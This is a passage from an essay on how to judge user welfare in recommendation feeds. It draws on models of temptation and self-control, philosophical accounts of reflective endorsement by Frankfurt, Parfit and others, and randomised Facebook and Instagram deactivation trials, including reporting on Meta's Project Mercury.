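|---|---|---|---|---|
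| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 items | 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 items | 14 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.9 | 0.909 | 20 items | 0 |

Suppose a company tests two changes to the original feed. The first makes it more moreish, and the second keeps it interesting for longer. Both raise the average session from 10 items to 14, so they look equally successful by session length, even though the first lowers the user's welfare by 4 and the second raises it by 4.

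The full distribution of session lengths may not help either. A feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 produces the same distribution as one with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, because the log records only the total of wanted and unwanted items. Yet if v is 3, the user's welfare is 16 on the first feed, where her interest outlasts the pull, and 1 on the second.

If the company keeps making the original feed more moreish, sessions lengthen until p reaches about 0.909. The average session is then 20 items, and the ten unwanted ones cancel what she gained from the ten she wanted. If p rises any further, she stops visiting, and engagement drops from its highest level to zero. Becker and Murphy also predicted abrupt quitting, but their consumer quits because past use has changed what she enjoys. Kleinberg and colleagues leave that effect out, and their user quits because she expects to lose control once she starts.

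In this model, a more tempting feed can leave the user better off, since content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, with q still at 0.9. Welfare then climbs from 10 to about 14.7 at p = 0.68, before falling to zero at about p = 0.95. Longer sessions therefore go with higher welfare only until p reaches 0.68. A company that removed all temptation would leave this user worse off than one that allowed a fair amount.

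### What could reveal the pull

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out whether users stay for long sessions because they value the content or because they find it hard to stop. It could survey users briefly or count how many people visit at all. Users differ in what else they could be doing, so making a feed harder to stop using should drive some of them away while those who remain stay longer. A company that tracks only session length would miss the people who left.

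A platform could also insert a break into the feed. Someone who still wants more will carry on, but a user held only by her impulsive self gets a chance to leave. If many people leave at the break, the content is probably very moreish, though some might leave because the break is annoying. As Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge, such tests depend on the designer's understanding of what a feature does to people, which the data can't supply.

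Engagement and welfare can also diverge without any temptation. Ten instructional videos may hold a user longer than one short video that teaches the same thing. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) analyses a model in which users always choose the option with the highest utility. Most users like popular items moderately and dislike niche ones, while a minority love the niche ones. If that minority is small enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows niche items to anyone, so it never learns who would love them. In one case, mixing in some niche items at the start and learning from users' responses lowered engagement by 0.12% and raised utility by 53%.

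Evidence that engagement is a poor measure of welfare does not by itself show that users lack self-control. A company that blamed temptation for a gap between engagement and welfare might add breaks and time limits when its users needed more varied recommendations.

### A recommender that allows for temptation

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) proposes a recommender that helps users resist temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues model how long a user stays, whereas this paper models which item the user picks. Its model therefore suits Netflix or YouTube, where people choose from a page, better than a feed, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

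Every item has two scores for each user. Enrichment is the value she gets from it, and temptation is its immediate appeal. She picks whichever available option has the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means she chooses mostly on impulse. Her options always include something off the platform. An example with invented scores and λ = 0.25 shows why that matters.

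| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Gossip clip | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Off the platform: scrolling another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Off the platform: revising for an exam | 10 | 2 | 4.00 |

If the user would otherwise scroll another app, recommending the documentary does her no good, because she will ignore it and get an enrichment of 1 from scrolling. The science show is tempting enough that she will watch it, and it gives her 5. If she would otherwise revise, which gives her 10, recommending the science show harms her by luring her away. The platform should then recommend the documentary, because she will ignore it and revise.

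The first DVD that one of the researchers ordered from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours. The researcher returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched the film on a fifteen-hour flight, with little else to do.

A platform seldom knows what a user's alternative is, so Anwar and colleagues work with probabilities. For each item, the recommender calculates

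(chance she picks it × its enrichment) + (chance she doesn't × the average enrichment of what she would do instead)

and recommends the item with the highest total. If scrolling and revising are equally likely in the example, the documentary scores 5.5, the science show 5 and the gossip clip 2. Anwar and colleagues prove that this "greedy" rule, which looks only at the current choice, also gives the most enrichment over many rounds. The proof assumes that the platform knows every score and how likely each alternative is.

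The model also implies that a longer list of recommendations can make a user worse off. A user who sees only the science show gets 5, but if the gossip clip appears beside it, she picks the clip and gets 2. A user with perfect self-control could ignore the extra item. Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about pages of previews. If each preview has a 20% chance of drawing in the impulsive self, a page of ten has an 89% chance that at least one will.

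### How the recommender tells enrichment from temptation

Clicks alone can't separate an item's enrichment score from its temptation score, because each click reflects a mixture of both. Anwar and colleagues add ratings, which they treat as another mixture of the two. They assume that enrichment counts for more in a user's ratings than in her choices, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. A film that people click on often but rate poorly therefore gets a high temptation score.

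The data can't confirm this assumption. A sceptic might believe the opposite, that people choose what enriches them and rate films to look cultured. If he swapped the labels "enrichment" and "temptation" on every item and reversed the weights, the model would predict exactly the same clicks and ratings, but the recommender would steer people toward what Anwar and colleagues called temptation. The method also needs the average enrichment of a user's alternatives. Anwar and colleagues suggest getting this from surveys, which again requires trusting what people report.

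On simulated users, the recommender gave more enrichment than four simpler methods. When the platform's items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings, because it kept people away from those alternatives.

The researchers also used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It contains no record of what anyone saw recommended or clicked on, so they constructed one. They sampled users and films, then took 25 ratings from each user and put them in chronological order. They treated each rating as a choice from a list that a ratings-based recommender would have shown at that moment. If the film was outside their sample, they counted it as something the user had done off the platform. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on MovieLens ratings, and used that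 assumption to estimate how tempting each film was.

The researchers then treated these estimates as true and simulated 50 more rounds of viewing. Their recommender produced more enrichment than one based on ratings and one based on clicks. This is weak evidence that it would help real viewers, because none followed its recommendations or reported being better off. The researchers had also already proved that the greedy rule does best when the platform knows the scores, and here it did, because the simulation used the estimated scores as the true ones.

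### What follows when two choices conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers a way to judge welfare without first deciding which self is the real one. Under its criterion, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, no matter when she chooses or how the options are presented.

Suppose the user might stop after twenty minutes, stay until eleven, or stay until three in the morning. At breakfast she prefers to stop after twenty minutes, with eleven o'clock as her second choice. By 9.20 she wants to stay until eleven, but would still rather stop at once than stay until three. Staying until three is her last choice at both times, so by this criterion it is worse for her than either alternative. The criterion doesn't rank the other two, because her preference between them changes. This partial ranking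 is enough to show that a feed that keeps her up until three makes her worse off, but not to settle whether a company should enforce her limit.

The same ambiguity affects consumer surplus. Suppose that at breakfast she would pay up to $2 to make the limit binding, but at 9.20 she would want at least $3 to accept it. If someone enforces the limit, she is clearly better off only if she also receives more than $3, and clearly worse off only if she has to pay more than $2. Anywhere between paying $2 and receiving $3, her two choices imply different answers. This range narrows as a person's choices become more consistent, and disappears when they are fully consistent.

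When a person's choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion leaves the conflict unresolved. They prove that no other criterion can rank more options without overruling some of the person's choices. To rank the remaining options, someone has to show that one of the conflicting choices shouldn't count.

One reason to exclude a choice is that the person misunderstood her options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Nobody concludes that they prefer the risk. The user's choice at 9.20 might be a mistake of this kind if she thought she was agreeing to one more clip but kept watching until eleven. A simple test of what she knew could provide evidence. If she knew the time and how tired she would be, she did not make this kind of mistake, even if she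 regrets the choice the next day.

A record of her choices can't show whether the breakfast choice is the better guide. Someone could argue that it is, because she made it calmly. Bernheim and Rangel reply that someone could equally argue that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, and think about it too abstractly from a distance.

The user's limit is a commitment device, a restriction she adopts now to bind her later choices. It seems to show which self she sides with, but she might well choose differently in the middle of a video. Bernheim and Rangel object that a choice of this kind can't decide whether distant choices deserve more respect than immediate ones. Anwar and colleagues expect that people would choose their recommender over one based on engagement, and suggest that a platform could offer that choice at the start. But a person signing up is also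 choosing from a distance, so the same objection applies.

Bernheim and Rangel find one way to derive something close to the long-run view from choices. It counts only decisions that fix a whole plan at once, because a person who decides in stages keeps changing her point of view. In ordinary problems of spreading consumption over time, the best plan is then the one she would choose at the very first moment. Present bias still inflates the value of that moment, but this hardly matters if the moment is short.

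The first moment gets this special status partly because, at any later moment, part of the plan is already in the past. Nobody can choose the past, so no choice reveals how she would then want that part to have gone. Bernheim and Rangel also admit that they have no general test for when a group of choices is coherent enough to be a guide.

### The case for the reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. Their welfare formula therefore counts every item in the overrun as a loss of W, however much the user enjoys it. In the feed with p = 0.8, four unwanted items reduce her welfare from 10 to 6. A hedonist would also count the pleasure those items give her. If each gave her pleasure worth 1.5, her welfare would be 12, and the more moreish feed would be better for her than the original.

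Defenders can reply that users get little pleasure from the time they spend beyond what they intended. Anwar and colleagues cite YouTube users who felt "sucked down a rabbit hole" and spent a long time on videos they considered mediocre. The reply may often be true, but it is a claim about how people feel, and researchers can check it without deciding which self is real.

A better argument comes from the formula for present bias. On Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday the user agrees that Thursday's session should end after twenty minutes. She disagrees only on Thursday night, and even then she wants Friday's session to end on time. If every night's exception counts, she ends up with a week of late nights that she never wanted. The reflective view is the one she holds about every evening except the one she is in. But she can enjoy Thursday's videos only on Thursday night, so she may know something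 then that she doesn't know at other times.

Anwar and colleagues also argue that no recommender can be neutral between a user's impulsive and reflective selves. A company that ranks by clicks has chosen to serve the impulsive self, even if it considers itself neutral. They say that serving the reflective self is not paternalistic, because the goal comes from the user rather than from the company's idea of a good life. Some critics reply that people have no consistent inner preferences that a correction could recover.

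The defence is strongest when the user has stated her goal, for example by setting a twenty-minute limit, and much weaker when a researcher or company has to guess it. Milkman and colleagues took their idea of what Quickflix customers "should" watch from 145 American volunteers. A customer who kept putting off *Kokoda Frontline* may have been giving in to temptation, or may have decided she didn't want to see it.

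## The view that welfare is what users would endorse on reflection

Philosophers who stress reflection hold that what is good for a person is what has her reflective endorsement, the approval she gives, or would give, to a desire or activity after thinking it over. To find out which films a Quickflix customer should watch, they would ask the customer herself rather than a panel of volunteers. If she thinks about *Kokoda Frontline* and decides that she would rather not see it, she loses nothing by skipping it. Kleinberg and colleagues also gave priority to the reflective self, but they did so as an assumption of their model, while the philosophers try to explain why it has authority.

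### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in a 1971 essay, which Watson (1982) reprints in *Free Will* with his own reply. Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as watch the next clip, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He was mainly interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. To show that not every second-order desire is a volition, he described a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but does not want to take the drug. A teacher might similarly want to feel the pull that TikTok has on her pupils without wanting to spend her evenings on it.

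Frankfurt then compared three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always fights it, without success. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade he would try to renew it. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may reason carefully about how to get the drug but doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

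Three people might watch the same feed from nine to eleven every night. The unwilling user sets limits and overrides them, or deletes the app and reinstalls it two days later. The willing user likes ending her day this way, and if the feed began to bore her, she would look for new accounts until it gripped her again. The wanton user may be clever at skipping adverts, but she has no view on whether she wants to be someone who watches for two hours. Their viewing logs could be identical, although the deletions and limits might identify the unwilling user.

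If welfare is what users would endorse on reflection, the evening goes badly for the unwilling user and well for the willing one. The wanton user is a harder case because she has no opinion about her scrolling, and much late-night scrolling is probably like hers. A researcher would have to work out what she would say if she thought about it.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, though, not welfare. He held that the willing addict takes the drug freely, not that the drug is good for him. In his later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005), he allows that a person at peace with her own motives may still suffer terribly and fail. A theory of welfare based on his hierarchy of desires therefore needs the further premise that people's lives go better when they act on the desires they want to act on.

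### Why the higher desire should win

Watson objected that a second-order desire is only another desire. If a user wants to watch but wishes she didn't want to, calling the second desire higher doesn't explain why it should take priority. She may even have a third-order desire not to mind wanting to watch, because she is tired of feeling guilty about her phone. If the highest desire settled the matter, she would be right to keep watching, but a fourth-order desire could reverse that.

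Frankfurt had tried to preempt this objection in 1971 by arguing that the series can end without an arbitrary cut, because a decisive commitment to one desire leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought that this was either still arbitrary or an admission that only the commitment matters, not the ranking of desires. Frankfurt later compared the commitment to checking a sum, an analogy covered in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes. A person who stops checking because she is bored stops arbitrarily, but one who stops because she is sure of the answer expects every further check to agree.

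In his lectures, Frankfurt starts from the idea that people accept most of their desires without noticing, and that this acceptance makes the desires their own. For him, someone is wholehearted when she acts on the desire she wants to act on and no higher desire conflicts with it. A desire she rejects, however strong, gives her a problem to deal with but no reason to satisfy it. Frankfurt imagines feeling a sudden impulse to kill his beloved son, and he thinks it would be preposterous to say that he has a weak reason to do it that stronger reasons outweigh.

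This would support Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that clips are worth nothing to a user once her reflective self wants to leave. But she would have to disown the urge completely, and few people disown the urge to watch a fifteenth cooking video as completely as Frankfurt would disown that impulse. He also counts weary resignation to a desire as acceptance, so a user who has failed to quit so often that she no longer tries would have accepted her scrolling. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, doubts that Frankfurt's successive answers solve the problem.

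Frankfurt's account of caring is more useful here. He thinks that to care about something is to want to go on wanting it. Someone can want to flick a crumb away without minding if that wish disappeared. Researchers could ask users whether they would mind waking up tomorrow with no interest in the app. The willing user would mind, while someone who was merely resigned to using it might be relieved.

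Watson preferred to distinguish wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that she would say, in a calm and honest moment, make for a good life. She usually arrives at them by asking what is worth doing, not which of her desires she approves of. A user therefore doesn't need to examine her urges to ask whether two hours of clips is a good way to spend the evening.

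Two of Watson's observations make it harder to measure what users would endorse on reflection. First, a desire can influence someone's judgment while it lasts, so a user may sincerely think mid-session that another hour is worthwhile, though she thinks otherwise before and afterwards. Second, some aversions come only from upbringing. Watson describes a person who recoils from divorce despite seeing no justification for staying married. Similarly, a user whose parents called television idle might feel guilty about an evening of watching that she would defend if she thought about it.

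Watson later conceded that people sometimes do something for fun, without inner conflict, even though they don't think it is the best thing to do (also discussed in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes). For example, a user can fully approve of spending an evening watching clips without thinking it the best use of her time.

### A free drug every morning

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) gives an example that bears directly on counting clicks. Parfit proposes to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can always satisfy at once because he will give you ample supplies. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. You will spend the rest of your days as you do now.

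Parfit supposes that you would refuse, and that you would always regret it if he went ahead. But your desire not to be an addict might be fairly mild, since the only drawbacks are the thought of being addicted and the nuisance of carrying supplies. On a summative theory, a person's welfare is the total strength of their satisfied desires minus the total strength of their unsatisfied ones. If each morning's desire has a strength of 10 and your desire not to be an addict has a strength of 500, the theory implies that you are better off as an addict from the fifty-first morning, and that you gain another 10 every day. Parfit rejects this conclusion because having and satisfying these desires does you no good.

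Parfit shows that leaving out desires a person would prefer not to have does not fix the theory. Someone in severe pain strongly wants to be out of that state. She would prefer not to have this desire, because if she didn't dislike the state, it wouldn't be painful. The revised theory would therefore ignore her desire and absurdly imply that great pain could not be bad for her.

Parfit instead counts only global preferences, which are about someone's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become addicted, and once addicted you would prefer to stop. You took the morning desires into account when you formed these preferences, so Parfit doesn't count them again.

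A company that scores an evening by adding up clicks and completed views is using a summative theory but leaving out most of the negative entries. The user's evening would count as 360 satisfied desires, or as 720 if each clip lasted ten seconds instead of twenty. The log doesn't record that she wanted to ring her sister. As in Parfit's example of the addictive drug, the company may also help create the desires it then satisfies. And if satisfied desires simply add up, enough mildly welcome clips could outweigh anything else in her life. Parfit similarly points out that, on a summative theory, fifty superb years are worse than a long enough life that is barely worth living.

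Many clips give pleasure, which a hedonist can count, whereas Parfit's injection gives none, so the example doesn't show that clips are worthless. Also, not every complaint about one's habits expresses the kind of global preference Parfit needs. A user who says she spends too long on her phone may have failed to take into account the clips that made her laugh, because she has forgotten them.

*Life satisfaction and its discontents* (Plant, 2025) argues that life satisfaction theories of well-being are indistinguishable from a global desire theory. If so, life satisfaction surveys already measure something like Parfit's global preferences. But a single score for a whole life is a coarse way to judge a change to a feed.

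### What a fully informed user would want

People can be wrong about large choices as well as small ones. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Idealised accounts therefore base a person's welfare on what she would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly.

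The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt asked which desires she would still have after repeatedly and vividly calling the relevant information to mind. For example, a user might lose the urge to open an app after spending a few evenings recalling what the last hundred clips were like.

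Peter Railton, another philosopher, refined this view by defining a person's good as what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses this as the "advice model". The refinement matters because what a person needs depends on what she knows. A user who knew everything would have no use for a video on sharpening a chisel, but she might well want her actual self to watch it.

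On these accounts, the user is the final judge of what is good for her. If she would still choose two hours of clips a night after learning everything relevant, the clips are good for her. Parfit cites John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass although he could make great progress in applied mathematics. If full information didn't change the man's mind, these theories would imply that counting grass might be best for him. Anyone who can't accept that will want to limit what it is rational to desire, or to list things that are good for people regardless of what they want.

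The philosopher David Enoch questioned why we should idealise desires at all. It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if something is good for a person because she wants it, Enoch asked what reason there is to correct her wants. Sobel answers that people form desires from an impression of what a thing is like, and information makes the desire a response to the thing itself. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though she would love it if she tried it.

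Edelman and colleagues raise the more practical difficulty that the idea of a preference doesn't determine what counts as full information, so someone has to make that judgment from outside. That person has to decide, for example, whether a user needs to know how she slept after each late night or how lonely her sister was, and in doing so partly decides what matters in her life.

### Whether anyone could compare the lives

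Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a "birds-eye point of view", from which someone would know what it would be like to live each of her possible lives. A person can come fairly close to this view when judging a single evening, but doing so is much harder when she wants to know whether her life would have gone better had she never owned a smartphone.

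Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. A written report may not convey what a life is like from the inside, so the judge might have to live both lives. If she lived the phoneless life second, she would remember the other one, and so would not experience it as someone who had never seen a feed would. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all her memories at the end, she would have two sets of judgments, formed when she cared about different things, and no obvious way to combine them.

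Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's point that people are able to value things as they do partly because of the limits that full information would remove. Murphy also describes Rosati's objection that an idealised self would lack authority over the actual person. Even if a fully informed version of a user could exist, she might be so different that the user would have no reason to take her advice.

Loeb (1995) objects that these theories treat the question of what is good as a question about which desires information would cause a person to have. Information can change a desire without improving it, as when graphic footage of an operation puts a patient off surgery she needs. Loeb concludes that philosophers should abandon the approach.

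The best reply to Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms is to require less information. People compare lives they haven't led whenever they choose a career or advise a friend, and they learn a good deal from what others tell them. Their judgments are fallible, but often better than no judgment. Some lives may have no ranking, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, but that needn't stop anyone from ranking the rest. Murphy allows that a theory that requires less information might escape the criticisms.

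Another response is to give up the single vantage point. According to *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, not on how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. Someone would then judge the phoneless life by how it seemed to the woman living it, but would still need a way to compare her feelings with those of the woman who had a phone.

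Most ranking decisions only require users to compare evenings much like those they have already had. The objections are more serious for someone who has had a feed since childhood. She has no memory of adult life without one, and the feed may have shaped the standards by which she judges.

### Learning about oneself from a feed

Brown applies Frankfurt's ideas to recommender systems in an argument about authenticity. To be authentic, a person must act on the desires she endorses and understand herself well enough to know which those are. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She may not realise this until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer.

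Brown argues that current recommender systems frustrate users' second-order desires by design, because they learn from behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people want to want. This claim goes further than Brown's evidence from behavioural signals. The twelve-second pause has six possible explanations, so we can't tell from a log whether a user endorses her viewing or objects to it. If she endorses it, a system that follows her behaviour serves her very well. To show that many users object, Brown needs other evidence, such as an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own phone use and still had them in place in the final weeks.

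Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle has warned against relying on algorithms to learn what is in one's own mind, as someone would if she concluded that she was angry only because of a reading from her wristband. Brown replies that the recommendations prompted House to ask a question, which she answered herself rather than deferring to the software.

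But a user who doesn't know why she sees an item may draw the wrong conclusion. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman whose feed contains many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah decides she must behave like a conservative, and limits contact with her conservative relatives. But the system may have shown her the posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents.

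Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their choices. These aims can conflict with self-discovery. If House had received only the music she asked for, she would probably never have seen the playlist. Brown suggests telling a user that she often engages with content popular among a certain group and asking whether she would like more. A system that perfectly followed a user's present second-order desires might keep her from discovering better ones, which is a problem for the reflective view itself.

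### Asking people to reflect

To measure reflective endorsement, researchers must decide who reflects, when, for how long and with what information. A user can plan in advance, look back afterwards, or deliberate at leisure.

An advance plan, such as a time limit, is easy to record, and a user makes it before the temptation to scroll can affect her judgment. But she doesn't yet know how tiring her day will be or what the feed will contain. Bernheim and Rangel's doubt also applies, since people may think too abstractly about future pleasures.

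A user looking back on an evening knows how it turned out. Her regret may still come from tiredness or upbringing, and a lack of regret proves little. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He stays at home and never regrets it, but if he had gone to the party, he would never have regretted that either. If a lack of regret showed that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other.

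Parfit's solution is to compare how strongly he would have preferred each evening. If he would be only mildly glad of the party but very glad of the play, the play gives him the better evening. If he goes to the play, nobody can ask him how glad he would have been of the party. But an experimenter could stop an app after twenty minutes on randomly chosen nights and ask users every morning how glad they were of the previous evening.

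Deliberation comes closest to the idealised accounts, because a user can take her time, look at her own records and hear what others think. She couldn't do this for 360 clips a night, so she would have to consider kinds of content, or general rules that a company could apply. Deliberation may also create the preference it is supposed to uncover. Brown notes that people form some preferences only when someone asks about them, and Watson admits it is something of a fiction that most people have a worked-out idea of the good life. Frankfurt's comparison with checking a sum suggests that the user can stop once further thought no longer changes her answer. A researcher could test for this by asking her again a month later.

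The three methods can disagree about a single evening. Suppose a user sets herself a twenty-minute limit on Monday morning. That night she overrides it and comes across clips by a woman whose mother has dementia, in which she recognises her own mother. On Tuesday she is tired but glad she stayed up. The evening was a failure judged by her plan but a success judged in hindsight.

On Saturday she goes through the log with her sister. The six clips lasted two minutes altogether, and she can hardly remember the other 354. She decides that she would have liked to see those six within her twenty minutes and then ring her sister. A company that enforced her plan would have made her miss them, while one that relied on Tuesday's answer would have had no reason to show them earlier. On Saturday she prefers an evening that the app never offered her, and she could reach that judgment only after watching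 the other 354 clips.

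## The view that welfare is how people feel and live

A user who spends much of her Saturday going through 360 clips with her sister may still be wrong about which evening was good for her. Well-being researchers ask how she has been feeling and how satisfied she is with her life, rather than what she wants or would want after thinking it over. Some also look at how she sleeps, how well she concentrates and how much she sees her friends.

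They do so because a preference is partly a prediction, and people are often bad at predicting their own feelings. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, with colleagues, found that young academics expected to be unhappy for years if their university refused them tenure. But a few years after the decision, those who had been refused were about as happy as those who got tenure. If a user overrates what an app does for her mood, her choices, time limits and considered judgments will reflect that mistake. Researchers who measure her mood directly don't have to rely on what she expected.

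### Feelings or goods

Subjective well-being is how people say they feel and how satisfied they say they are with their lives. The two can differ. A new parent, for example, may be tired and irritable all week and still be more satisfied with life than before. A hedonist counts only the feelings, while someone who believes in objective goods would also count sleep, knowledge or friendship directly.

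The difference matters when a change improves how people feel but worsens how they live, or the reverse. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left reported higher subjective well-being. They also spent more time with friends and family, watched more television alone, became less politically polarised and knew less about the news. A hedonist would judge the change by the first result alone. Someone who thinks welfare consists of several goods has to weigh time with friends against knowing less about the news, which is a value judgment, just like choosing how much a comment counts in a ranking formula.

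In a later experiment that set time limits and paid people to use social media less, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that participants mainly gained in concentration, while their happiness did not change significantly. Whether better concentration is itself a gain in welfare depends on the version of the view.

### How a deactivation trial works

Comparing heavy users with light ones is unreliable, because unhappy people may turn to an app for company. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, tried the standard corrections for this on their own data. The corrected estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. A deactivation trial avoids the problem by randomly choosing who leaves the app. Theirs was the largest such trial when it appeared, with separate experiments on Facebook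 and Instagram before the 2020 presidential election.

Meta, which owns both platforms, put an invitation at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. People who clicked said how much they would need to be paid each week to deactivate their accounts, and only those willing to do it for $25 could continue. The researchers then dropped anyone who used the platform for less than 15 minutes a day, which left 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram.

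They offered a random 27% of these people $150 to stay off for six weeks, and offered the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because everyone was paid to leave for the first week, both groups saw themselves as part of a study about quitting, and the trial measures the effect of five further weeks away. Anyone could log back in and lose the money. During those five weeks, about 90% of the control group used the platform on a given day, compared with 15–20% of those paid to stay away.

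Since some people came back early, the plain difference between the groups understates what staying away does. The researchers corrected for this, in essence, by dividing:

effect of staying off = difference in average score ÷ difference in how far the groups stayed off

In the denominator, someone who never used the platform counts as 1, and someone who used it as much as the average member of the control group counts as 0. The Facebook groups differed by 0.871 on this scale, so a difference in scores of 0.052 would mean an effect of 0.052 / 0.871, or 0.060.

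The scores came from three survey questions about how often people had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks, answered on a scale from "never" (0) to "all of the time" (4). The researchers reversed the scale for depression and anxiety, so that higher always meant better, and combined the answers into an index. They expressed the results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ. On the happiness question, one SD is about 0.8 of a step, most of the way from "sometimes" to "often".

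### Small gains

Staying away improved every measure a little, on both platforms.

| Improvement, in SD | Without Facebook | Without Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Index of all three | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 0.028 | 0.024 |

The Facebook results are unlikely to be due to chance, except perhaps the one for anxiety. For Instagram, only the index and happiness pass the usual statistical test. The researchers had planned to examine 61 outcomes, most of them political, and the index no longer passes once they correct for that number, because with that many tests a few will look significant by luck.

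The gain was somewhat larger in the 2018 trial, at about 0.09 SD in a comparison of 1,637 people. Participants also continued to use Facebook much less after the payments stopped, which suggests that they did not spend the four weeks wanting to return.

None of these effects is large. An improvement of 0.06 SD would move a person in the middle past two or three people in every hundred, and one of 0.09 SD past three or four. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change in 2020 was 0.038 of a step. That is the same average as if one person in 26 had moved up a step, say from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often", and nobody else had changed. Allcott and colleagues compare the gains with those from psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which average 0.27 SD. Leaving Facebook had 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram 15%.

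Some people can be affected much more than a small average suggests. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group of users, while people over 35 gained most from leaving Facebook. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the results would need to be confirmed in another trial. In the 2018 trial, people who felt worse to begin with gained more, but the 2020 trial, with a far larger sample, showed no clear difference.

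### Project Mercury

Meta also ran its own deactivation study in 2020, code-named Project Mercury. It became public in November 2025 through a court filing by American school districts that are suing Meta and other companies. According to Carrier Management (2025), Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and dismissed the results internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee worried that keeping quiet would be like the tobacco industry hiding what it knew about cigarettes, according to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025).

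Meta replied that it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman Andy Stone called it a pilot and said it found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, as IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* reports.

Stone's objection is reasonable, since people who quit an app know they have quit and may feel better because they expect to. But Meta helped run a better study than the pilot that same autumn. Its staff worked on the 2020 election trial with outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis and the text. That trial also found that people felt slightly better without Facebook.

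The passages reporters quoted from the filing don't include the number of participants or the size of the effect, so Project Mercury adds little to the published evidence about users' moods. It matters more as evidence of what Meta knew. The allegations may never get a full hearing because Meta has been settling cases, although a federal judge let one school district's claims go forward in the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every American state and territory over claims of harm to teenagers, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

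### Why reviews of the trials disagree

Several teams have pooled the results of smaller experiments and reached conflicting conclusions. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026, combines 35 studies with 7,160 participants. It estimates that restricting social media improves well-being by 0.36 standard deviations, symptoms of depression by 0.22 and anxiety by 0.19. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on ten trials with 1,491 people.

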